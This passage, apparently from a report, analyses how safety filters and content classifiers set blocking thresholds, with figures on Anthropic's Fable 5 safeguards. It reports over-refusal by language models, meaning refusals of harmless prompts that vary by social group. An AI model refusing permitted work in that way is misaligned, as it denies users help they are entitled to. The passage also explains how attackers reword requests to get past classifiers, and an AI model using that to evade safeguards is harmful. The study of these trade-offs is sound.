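At α = 40%, the adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold, used the backup less and reached slightly more goals. But every filter cut the number of goals reached from about six to about one, which is a large loss in exchange for a guarantee about learned estimates.

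### Is the allowed set least restrictive?

For a fixed score and fixed calibration data, the conformal threshold is the least restrictive one that the method can justify. With 99 hazards in the calibration data, moving the threshold from the fifth smallest score to the sixth would increase the average miss rate from 5% to 6%, and lowering it would block more actions.

This no longer holds once the designer can choose the score. Two filters with different scores can both meet a 5% limit while each allows actions that the other blocks. A merged filter that allows whatever either of them allows could miss up to 10% of hazards. As with the delivery robot's two short cuts, there may be several acceptable filters and no acceptable way to combine them. The ensemble of Tabbara and colleagues allows any action that at least one of its five networks allows. They calibrated each network to an error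 rate of 6%, so the ensemble's error rate could reach 30% in the worst case. Only the second round of tests measures the ensemble's actual performance.

Calibration can also supply the set of plausible models for the worst-case rule. *SafeCommit* (2026) does this for AI agents that act on stored information. It keeps a set of possible states of the world that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, and lets the agent commit to an action only if the action is safe in all of them. The agent can then commit to an unsafe action only if the true state is missing from the set, which happens with probability at most α. But a poor score makes the set large, and few actions may be safe in every state.

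In theory, an ideal score ranks actions by their true probability of being unsafe. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a filter that blocks from the top of this ranking down has the fewest false blocks of any filter that uses the same observations and allows at most 5% of hazards. A conformal filter approaches this ideal if its score puts actions in the same order and it has plenty of calibration data. Designers can compare two scores by counting false blocks on labelled safe actions, as Mootz and colleagues did, but they can't tell from the count how many false blocks an even better score would avoid.

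## How is the blocking threshold of a content classifier chosen?

Platforms and AI companies filter text much as engineers filter a robot's movements. A classifier scores each post, prompt or reply, and the operator blocks those that score above a threshold. But harmful text is harder to identify than a car hitting an obstacle, because a written policy defines what counts as harmful, and careful readers can disagree about whether a post violates it.

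*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested AI moderators on about 1,400 items from seven existing collections of labelled text. One collection, ToxiGen, contains statements about social groups that people have rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the 3s. Hu checked the labels by having two AI models relabel 150 of the items. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 and 0.87 against the original labels overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on the Aegis collection. The threshold matters most for borderline content, where the right label is also least certain.

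### A threshold from two costs

The expected-cost rule for the car on the unknown road also works for a classifier. Let p now be the probability that a request is harmful under the policy, and suppose that a miss is λ times as bad as a false block. Measured in false blocks, allowing the request costs pλ on average and blocking it costs 1 − p, so blocking is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

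The cut-off is 50% if both errors are equally bad, 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% if a miss is 999 times as bad.

λ can't be measured, so the operator has to choose it. A novelist, a parent and a platform's lawyer may each have a different λ for the same violent scene. λ also varies with the kind of harm. Someone might think missing an insult is four times as bad as a false block, and missing a recipe for a weapon is 10,000 times as bad. The thresholds would then be 20% and about 0.01%, so a single score for "harmful content" with a single threshold can't work for both.

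The rule also assumes that p is *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the requests with a score of 5% are harmful. Hu found that all six general-purpose language models in the main test were overconfident. A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) by a number T fitted on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

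Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, which can't move a probability across 50% but can move it across any other cut-off. Hu's observation that it changes none of the models' decisions therefore holds only at a cut-off of 50%. For Qwen2.5-32B, T was about 5.9, which turns a stated 1% probability of harm into about 31%. At a cut-off of 5%, the operator would allow an item with that 1% score before the correction and block it afterwards.

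### When harm is rare

Half of Hu's items are harmful, but real traffic is mostly harmless. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then stops 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are harmful is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%,$$

so over 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Even if the classifier blocked only 0.1% of the harmless requests, about 92% of its blocks would still be false.

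The classifier can still be worth using. Without it, the 100 misses do 100λ of harm. With it, the ten remaining misses do 10λ of harm and the false blocks do 9,999. Using the classifier therefore reduces total harm if 90λ > 9,999, or if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a false block. That seems unlikely for an insult but is easy to accept for instructions that could kill many people.

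A classifier's scores can also overstate the probability of harm when harmful requests are rarer in real traffic than in the test data. Suppose half the test requests are harmful, and a score of 95% is accurate on them, which means odds of harm of 19 to 1. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, and nothing else differs, the odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and the same score means a probability of only about 0.2%. An operator who applied a 5% cut-off to the uncorrected score would block far too many requests.

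### Fixing the share of false blocks

An operator who can't settle on λ can instead choose the largest share of harmless requests it is willing to block, then lower the threshold until the classifier blocks that share. This threshold misses the fewest harmful requests within that limit. The classifier's score has to rank requests well, but it doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. Conformal calibration on safe actions is a version of this method with a statistical guarantee.

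*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how a limit on refusals of harmless prompts can set the threshold. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, and here it scored prompts before they reached a small language model. The test used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. Without a filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the whole system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the harmless ones. Limiting harmless refusals to 4% raised the threshold to 0.765, and the system then answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts.

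The choice of budget still implies a value of λ. Lowering Jev's threshold from 0.765 to 0.5 stopped 16 more harmful prompts and refused 17 more harmless ones, so on this test set the lower threshold is worthwhile if a miss is at least slightly worse than a false block. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, each extra harmful prompt stopped would come with about 303 extra false blocks. The real figure would probably be lower, because ordinary harmless requests sound less dangerous than the harmless prompts in the test set. If harmful requests then became ten times rarer, the cost rule would raise the threshold, but a fixed budget would leave it unchanged, as though λ had become about ten times larger.

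A classifier can also refuse more harmless prompts than the operator's limit allows. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold, with a limit of 10% on refusals of harmless prompts. On the remaining prompts, the system refused 14% of the harmless ones. There were only 100 harmless prompts in that remainder, so chance may explain the difference, but an operator with equally few examples would face the same uncertainty.

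### Moderators that err in opposite directions

Some operators choose among ready-made moderators instead of adjusting one threshold. Hu's benchmark helps them compare models by giving each one the same items and asking whether a moderator should flag them. Besides the six general-purpose models, Hu tested four *guards* (models built for moderation) and three other models for reference.

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B made very different kinds of error, which overall accuracy did not show. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless content and missed 8% of the harmful content, while OLMo flagged 10% of the harmless content and missed 54% of the harmful content. Llama flagged a harmless description of coming out to one's parents. OLMo let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, perhaps because it contains no slur.

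These profiles depend partly on how the question is presented. The models chose option A to flag or option B not to, and a preference for one letter can act like an unintended threshold. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false alarms on a collection of moral judgements rose from 3% to 73%, and its misses fell from 80% to 2%.

To compare moderators, Hu adds up the expected cost per item,

$$R=(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}+\pi\lambda\cdot\text{miss rate},$$

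where π is the share of content that is harmful. The table applies this formula to 1,000 items, 50 of them harmful, using Hu's error rates. The unit of cost is one false alarm.

| Moderator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if λ = 5 | Cost if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | **116** | 303 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 141 | 286 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 198 | **264** |
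| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 228 | 634 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 277 | 333 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 825 | 883 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | 250 | 1,000 |

Among these moderators, gpt-4.1-mini has the lowest weighted error when a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm (λ = 5), but Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest when λ is 20. The ranking also depends on how common harmful content is. If λ is 20 but only 1% of the content is harmful, gpt-4.1-mini again has the lowest weighted error, at 106 compared with 202 for Qwen2.5-32B.

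Hu reports another reversal, in which OLMo is the best of the general-purpose models when harmful content is rare. But by the same error rates, flagging nothing would produce a lower loss than either model wherever OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B. For instance, with 1% harmful content and λ = 10, the loss per 1,000 items is 151 for OLMo, 193 for Qwen2.5-32B and 100 for no moderation. Any comparison of moderators should therefore include no moderation as an option.

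Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance between the two errors. This is true if each model picks the option to which it assigns the higher probability. An operator who can read that probability can also change the cut-off, and might get a better result from a model that looks poor in the table. The costs were also all calculated from benchmark items, some of them deliberately misleading, so they can't predict what a moderator would cost on a real platform.

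The four guards raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed much more harmful content. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Lowering its threshold would be a clumsy way to catch other types, since its score doesn't measure them.

### Asking a person

Between allowing and blocking, an operator can have someone look at the request. Suppose a review costs c, measured in false blocks, and the reviewer is always right. Review is then the cheapest choice if c is less than both pλ and 1 − p, which means

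$$\frac{c}{\lambda}<p<1-c.$$

With λ = 19 and c = 0.2, the operator should allow requests below about 1%, block those above 80% and send the rest to a reviewer. Without reviewers, the operator would have blocked everything above 5%, so in most of the range sent to review, a reviewer can allow requests that would otherwise be blocked.

Hu tested a simpler rule, which sends the least confident decisions to a person. The table gives the error rate for the decisions that remain automated.

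| Moderator | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Review helps only to the extent that a model is less confident when it is wrong. OLMo had the smallest calibration error of the five models in Hu's main ranking but gained the least from review, because it was confident about many of the harmful items it missed. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence.

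Reviewing the classifier's least confident decisions means reviewing items whose probability of harm is closest to 50%, which is the right choice only if wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing an item are equally bad. If allowing a harmful item is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (λ = 19), the cut-off is 5%, so an item with a 6% probability of harm is a borderline case even though the classifier counts as confident about it. The number of reviews needed is another limit. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, reviewers who checked only the blocked requests would need 10,089 reviews to confirm 90 harmful ones.

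A program can do some of this reviewing. In another set-up, Cognetti and Krishnamachari blocked prompts that scored at least 0.9 and allowed those below 0.3. The language model answered the prompts in between, and Jev scored each answer to decide whether to block it. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, but its answer scored 0.03 and was allowed. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers it reviewed, and one of the researchers judged six of them to be safe. With refusals of harmless prompts held at 4%, the best thresholds for this set-up let through answers to 3.9% of the harmful prompts, compared with 4.6% for a single threshold. This advantage disappeared on held-out prompts.

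### Falling back to a weaker model

Fable 5's backup is a weaker model, so a user with a harmless question still gets an answer. Such a *fallback* changes the cost rule. Suppose a fallback costs a harmless user only a fraction κ of what a refusal would, and the weaker model still gives a harmful user a fraction ρ of the dangerous help. Blocking is then cheaper when

$$p>\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+(1-\rho)\lambda}.$$

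With λ = 19, κ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the cut-off falls from 5% to about 1.2%. A milder intervention is therefore justified more often. If the weaker model were just as dangerous, ρ would be 1 and the fallback would never be worthwhile.

How mild a fallback is depends on how the switch to another model happens. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a narrower filter for weapons-related content, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says that users whose messages are blocked can switch to the older Sonnet 4 themselves. With Fable 5, the company's apps switch automatically and label the answer with the name of the model that gave it. Programs that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a plain refusal unless the developer sets up a fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

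Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes other burdens. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the same passage may trigger the classifier again. To hinder coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output.

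Users can complain about a wrong fallback only if they know it happened. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that, without notifying the user, made the model give worse help with developing advanced language models. The blogger Simon Willison reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback.

### The biology classifier of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain the narrower blocking was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the model had become better at real scientific tasks. According to the system card, the underlying model could probably speed up expert teams developing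 new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

Anthropic says the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That would have withheld the model from everyone, including people who wanted it for programming or accounting. A very broad filter in one field was less restrictive than a delay, though biologists gained little from this choice.

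The cost rule can also lead to such a filter, although Anthropic published no value for λ. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false block, the classifier would block any question with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of question is harmful less often than that would take about 3.7 million examples, all harmless, by the Clopper-Pearson formula used for the delivery robot's test runs. A developer who accepted such a λ but didn't have that many examples would end up blocking whole topics.

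Some of the false blocks were deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of content that the classifier blocks even though it is very probably harmless. The margin exists partly because dangerous and beneficial research can look alike. Producing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against, and attackers can present their work as ordinary research. A classifier that reads only the text can't tell a researcher from an attacker when either could have written the same words.

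Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback at launch, according to Anthropic. This figure covers all the classifiers together and counts both correct and false blocks. It is also an average over all users, so it could be below 5% even if biology came up in 3% of sessions and every one of those triggered a fallback.

An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives some idea of the rate within biology. It put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, to Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code:

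| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, answered all 120 questions. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology may be due to chance, but a score that measured danger should have been much higher for virology than for questions about natural selection in giraffes. The result suggests that the classifier mainly recognised biology as a topic. If so, no threshold could have separated the schoolwork from the dangerous requests.

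### What changed in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. A drop like this can happen in different ways. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 100 of which the policy was meant to stop, and the new one blocks only 150 of those 1,000.

- **A higher threshold** allows more of everything. The 150 blocks might include only 70 of the 100 harmful requests, so 30 get through.
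- **Better discrimination** gives harmful and harmless requests more distinct scores. The 150 blocks might include 98 of the 100 harmful requests.
- **A rewritten policy** changes what counts as harmful. If the new policy forbids only 60 of the original 100 requests, a classifier that blocks those 60 has no misses on paper, even if it allows the other 40.

Anthropic describes a combination of the last two. It rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should catch, setting out harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. In the announcement, Anthropic shows the result as a boundary moved closer to the dangerous content, but doesn't say whether the numerical threshold also changed or how much each step contributed.

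The announcement also gives no false-block rate or miss rate for either classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new one would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve both good and bad ends. That is somewhat reassuring, but an 85% drop in fallbacks is compatible with almost any change in the number of misses. The percentage also doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifier still blocks. An 85% cut would leave 15% of harmless biology questions blocked if all of them were blocked before, but only 5% if a third were.

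In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% figure differently, as the drop in how often the classifier fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the figure had been for all biology-related fallbacks, including correct ones. The two drops would be equal only by coincidence or if nearly all the fallbacks came from such harmless requests. By September, Anthropic also counted biology among the areas with its lowest false-positive rates, again without giving the rates.

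A change of policy can reduce the number of false blocks. In the same release, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Code, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Some requests that had been correctly blocked under the old rules were permitted under the new ones.

The biology safeguards changed less after August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Everyday health questions and schoolwork now mostly reach the stronger model, but virology, toxicology and drug design still tend to go to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes strong biology safeguards and directs biomedical researchers to verified access. Verified access relies on information about the user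 that no threshold on the text can provide.

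## Who bears the cost when safe actions are blocked?

The cost ratio λ compares misses with false blocks as though both harmed the same person. In practice they harm different people, and the operator who sets the threshold bears only part of the harm from either.

### Who pays for each error

When Fable 5 sends a pharmacologist's harmless question to a weaker model, the pharmacologist loses time or gets a worse answer, and Anthropic may lose a customer. The public may lose whatever the work would have produced. At launch, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Biologists outside Anthropic could not get this speedup from Fable 5.

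Failing to block a dangerous action mostly harms people who never used the model, such as the victims of a weapon or the owners of a hacked computer. They have no say in the threshold for blocking, and the operator pays for their losses only as far as courts, regulators or angry customers force it to.

Suppose the operator feels a fraction f_b of the cost of each false block and a fraction f_m of the cost of each miss. If it considers only its own losses, it acts as though the cost ratio were

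$$\lambda_{\text{operator}}=\lambda\cdot\frac{f_m}{f_b}.$$

An operator blocks too much if it bears 10% of the harm from false blocks and 50% of the harm from misses, because it then acts as if λ were five times its true value. If annoyed customers leave, so that the operator bears 50% of the harm from false blocks but only 1% of the harm from misses, it acts as if λ were a fiftieth of its true value and blocks too little.

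### Should users pay?

The best argument for placing the burden of false blocks on users starts from consent. Users choose the tool, benefit from it and can take a question elsewhere, whereas the victims of misuse never agreed to the risk. Most false blocks also do only minor, reversible harm, while some missed misuse does serious and permanent harm. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way about biology. The argument is strong when a false block takes minutes of a user's time and missed misuse could kill many people.

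The best argument against making users bear the burden of blocked safe actions is that the users who are blocked are often not the ones who benefit. Programmers got Fable 5 earlier because biologists put up with the blocks. Being free to use another model also helps little if no other model is as good. Blocking research affects third parties too, such as a patient whose treatment arrives a year late, who had no more say in the threshold for blocking than the victim of an attack.

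Fable 5's system card describes an exercise in which Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Blocking this kind of help could deprive plant pathologists of that time saving, but allowing it might save an attacker a similar amount of time.

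The disagreement is therefore partly about how many harmful actions the blocks actually prevent. Honest users often give up when blocked, but a determined attacker rewords the request and tries again.

### A 2% average can hide an 11% rate

Suppose a filter blocks 2% of safe requests. That figure is compatible with a rate of 1% for nine tenths of users and 11% for the rest, if everyone sends equally many safe requests:

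$$0.9\cdot 1\%+0.1\cdot 11\%=2\%.$$

Someone who makes 20 safe requests a week would be wrongly blocked about once every five weeks if 1% of safe requests are blocked, and about twice a week if 11% are. The difference matters more for an AI agent whose task stops at the first block. If the task takes 20 safe steps and the blocks are independent, it fails 18% of the time at the 1% rate and 90% of the time at the 11% rate.

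A gap like this can arise even when the classifier is unbiased. Suppose toxicologists and cooks each send 1,000 requests, and the classifier gives every request an accurate probability of harm, either 1% or 10%. The operator blocks everything above 5%. If 100 of the toxicologists' requests and ten of the cooks' score 10%, the filter blocks 90 of the toxicologists' 981 safe requests (9.2%) and nine of the cooks' 989 (0.9%). The filter applies the same threshold to both groups, but it blocks toxicologists' safe requests about ten times as often because more of their ordinary work resembles dangerous activity.

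### Limits that hold within each group

An operator can limit the false-block rate for each group by calibrating separately on that group's safe requests, as with night-time hazards. A 2% limit requires at least 49 safe examples per group.

To show with 95% confidence that the finished filter meets this limit for a group, an auditor needs to test 149 safe requests from that group, even if the filter blocks none of them. If the group sends 1% of all safe requests, the auditor needs a random sample of about 14,900 safe requests to get that many. An audit with only 20 requests from the group would find no false blocks about 10% of the time, even if the true rate were 11%.

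The operator also has to know who belongs to which group. Language is visible in the text, but profession, religion and disability usually aren't, and some users will not want to reveal them. Without that information, the operator can still protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of safe requests by keeping the overall rate of blocked safe requests to 0.2%, but the higher threshold this requires lets more harmful requests through.

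A classifier cannot always have both the same false-block rate and the same miss rate in two languages. Suppose its scores for safe requests follow the same bell curve in English and Swahili, with a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for harmful requests follow a curve of the same shape, centered 4 points higher in English but only 2.5 points higher in Swahili, because it was trained on less Swahili.

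| Language and threshold | Safe requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2% | 2.6% |
| Swahili, with the same false-block rate | 2% | 33% |
| Swahili, with the same miss rate | 29% | 2.6% |

No threshold for the Swahili filter matches the English filter on both error rates. The operator could equalise both rates by making the English filter worse, but that would help nobody. Better Swahili training data could reduce both, whereas moving the threshold only shifts harm between Swahili-speaking users and the people endangered by harmful Swahili requests.

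### Harmless prompts that mention a group

Language models also refuse requests themselves, without a separate filter. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts, with two other models as judges. It measured *over-refusal*, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, separately from *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03). The table shows results on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound risky.

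| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

One model can give fewer unsafe answers than another without refusing more safe requests. Airavata's users got about 50 times as many false refusals as Qwen's users, and Airavata also gave far more unsafe answers.

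Refusal rates also differed by social group. On the ToxiGen statements about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. A closely related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The people most likely to write that are members of the group the refusal is presumably meant to protect.

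The extra refusals did not come with extra protection. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.19% of harmful prompts about Jewish people and 0.04% of those about Muslims. Both rates are tiny, and the two judges disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe. They agreed much more about over-refusal, so the evidence for it is firmer.

### Who is asking, and in which language

A model may also respond to what users reveal about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to continue 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In one condition, the user said he was a Black, Singaporean or white man. In the other, the user stated no identity, but the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English. This produced 26,628 responses.

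Saying "I'm Black" raised the refusal rate, while writing the instruction in dialect cut refusals to almost zero. Haq and Saldías infer that the models' safety training reacts to explicit labels. The dialect prompts also produced more negative content, especially about politics and religion, so fewer refusals were not purely a gain. The researchers tested only one wording of the instruction per dialect, which they wrote with a language model's help and checked against linguistic guides. The effect may therefore be partly due to that wording, and real speakers might get different results.

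*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) compared 4,900 English prompts with Swahili translations. Each prompt asked the model to finish a neutral sentence about a social group, such as "A [group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language, so a model can answer all of these prompts.

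Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These are probably shares of the 169 refusals rather than refusal rates, because they match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals but don't match any whole number of the 50 prompts per group. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 60%, 40% and 30% of the harmless English prompts about these groups. The 3.4% average would then obscure a much larger difference than the one between 1% and 11%.

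Counting refusals can also miss part of the burden. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages, with translations and labels checked by native speakers. Each local scenario has two harmless requests and two harmful ones, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic alone. Nearly half of the specialised guard models scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed hazards and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier.

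Chat models often failed to help with harmful requests in these languages only because their answers were too poor to use. A user with a harmless request loses as much from an unusable answer as from a refusal, but a count of refusals would not include unusable answers.

### Uneven refusal of harmful prompts

Refusal is the right response to a harmful prompt, so a low refusal rate leaves the targeted group unprotected. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted 41 groups into 800 templates asking for abusive or stereotyped text. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models.

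On average, the models refused harmful requests about Mexicans, transgender people and Jews most often within their categories. They refused requests about Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists least often. GPT-4o's differences by gender were small enough to be due to chance. Developers may have concentrated on the groups that face the most abuse, which would be a defensible priority, but the models still miss more harmful requests about everyone else.

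If refusal rates differ between groups, a developer should lower every group's refusal rate for harmless prompts to that of the group refused least, and raise every group's refusal rate for harmful prompts to that of the group refused most. Equalising only the overall refusal rate could hide both inequalities, since one group might get more false refusals and another more correct ones.

### Verified access for professionals

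Some operators now check a user's identity and profession. In principle, this lets them allow more safe requests without allowing more harmful ones, but only for users who qualify.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives security professionals less restrictive classifiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code or look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but those models' classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. Anthropic aims to decide on an application or ask for more information within seven business days, and access to its Mythos models through other cloud providers takes about five more. That could be a long wait for someone responding to an attack in progress.

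Organisations apply once, and their administrators decide who gets a seat. Individuals need a paid plan and can get only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who tests systems by attacking them can't get the tier meant for that work. A consultant who wants to use the access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and Defense users have until 15 December 2026 to adopt stronger log-in security and stop using API keys.

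Some applicants can't qualify no matter how careful they are. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation for Specialized Access.

The wait was longer in biology. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a small number of researchers would soon get access to the model without its biology safeguards. In September, it still expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". Anthropic says it has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with less restrictive biology safeguards. It also said that a separate plan for scientists required a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution, and that even biologists and chemists on the plan could use only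 the Opus models at first.

OpenAI's rules also favour people affiliated with an institution. OpenAI says applicants for its biology programme must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. It offers a more permissive arrangement only to selected institutions with service agreements, which apply through their account representative, according to its help pages.

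These programmes can make things worse for people who stay outside them. Suppose users send 1,000 requests of a certain kind, of which 990 are legitimate and ten are harmful. The chance that any one request is harmful is 1%, so an operator that blocks requests only when that chance exceeds 5% allows them all. If a programme verifies the senders of 900 legitimate requests, 90 legitimate and ten harmful ones remain outside it. The chance of harm among these is 10%, so the same cut-off now blocks them all. An independent researcher whose requests haven't changed is blocked because the programme verified colleagues at universities. Operators can avoid this by continuing to allow unverified users the requests they could make before, so that the programme only adds access.

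Being a scientist doesn't prove good intentions either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026) puts the number of such cases at five in *Anthropic report*. Operators therefore have reason to keep monitoring people after verifying them, which adds a loss of privacy to the burdens on professionals.

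### The invisible safeguard of June 2026

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models. Users could not see this safeguard, although they could see the ones for biology and cybersecurity. According to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

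Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). This figure is also an average over all users. If developers of language models accounted for 1% of traffic and all the interventions fell on them, about 3% of their requests would be affected.

The next day, Anthropic decided to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports the explanation posted by the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making it robust takes time. The invisible safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed a quick release with "very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8,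 but keeping the safeguard robust would mean more false blocks until the classifiers improved.

The argument makes sense because an attacker who is notified of each block knows which attempts failed. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has a 10% chance of getting past a narrow classifier, independently of the others. An attacker who sees every block and tries 20 rewordings has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. To reduce that to 10%, the operator has to lower the chance per attempt to about 0.5%, which usually means blocking many more harmless requests. If the safeguard is invisible, the attacker can't easily tell which answer is good. Experts may still be able to test the answers, so hiding the safeguard slows them down but doesn't stop them.

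The invisible safeguard produced fewer false blocks, but each one badly harmed the user it affected. mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, argues that a user can work around a visible mistake but can't detect a silent one. Suppose a developer loses a working day of 480 minutes to a silent false block, looking for faults in deliberately weakened code, and ten minutes to a visible one. The visible safeguard could then cause up to 48 times as many false blocks before users as a whole lost more time. The true ratio is unknown, and mkotlikov doesn't estimate how many extra false blocks to expect. Outsiders also had difficulty checking the claim that the invisible version made very few mistakes, because the people affected didn't know to complain.

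Critics also questioned who benefited. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others, and the policy researcher Dean Ball said the safeguard strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. An operator may gain from a false block if the blocked user is a competitor. In that case f_b is negative, and the operator's private interest is a poor basis for setting the threshold.

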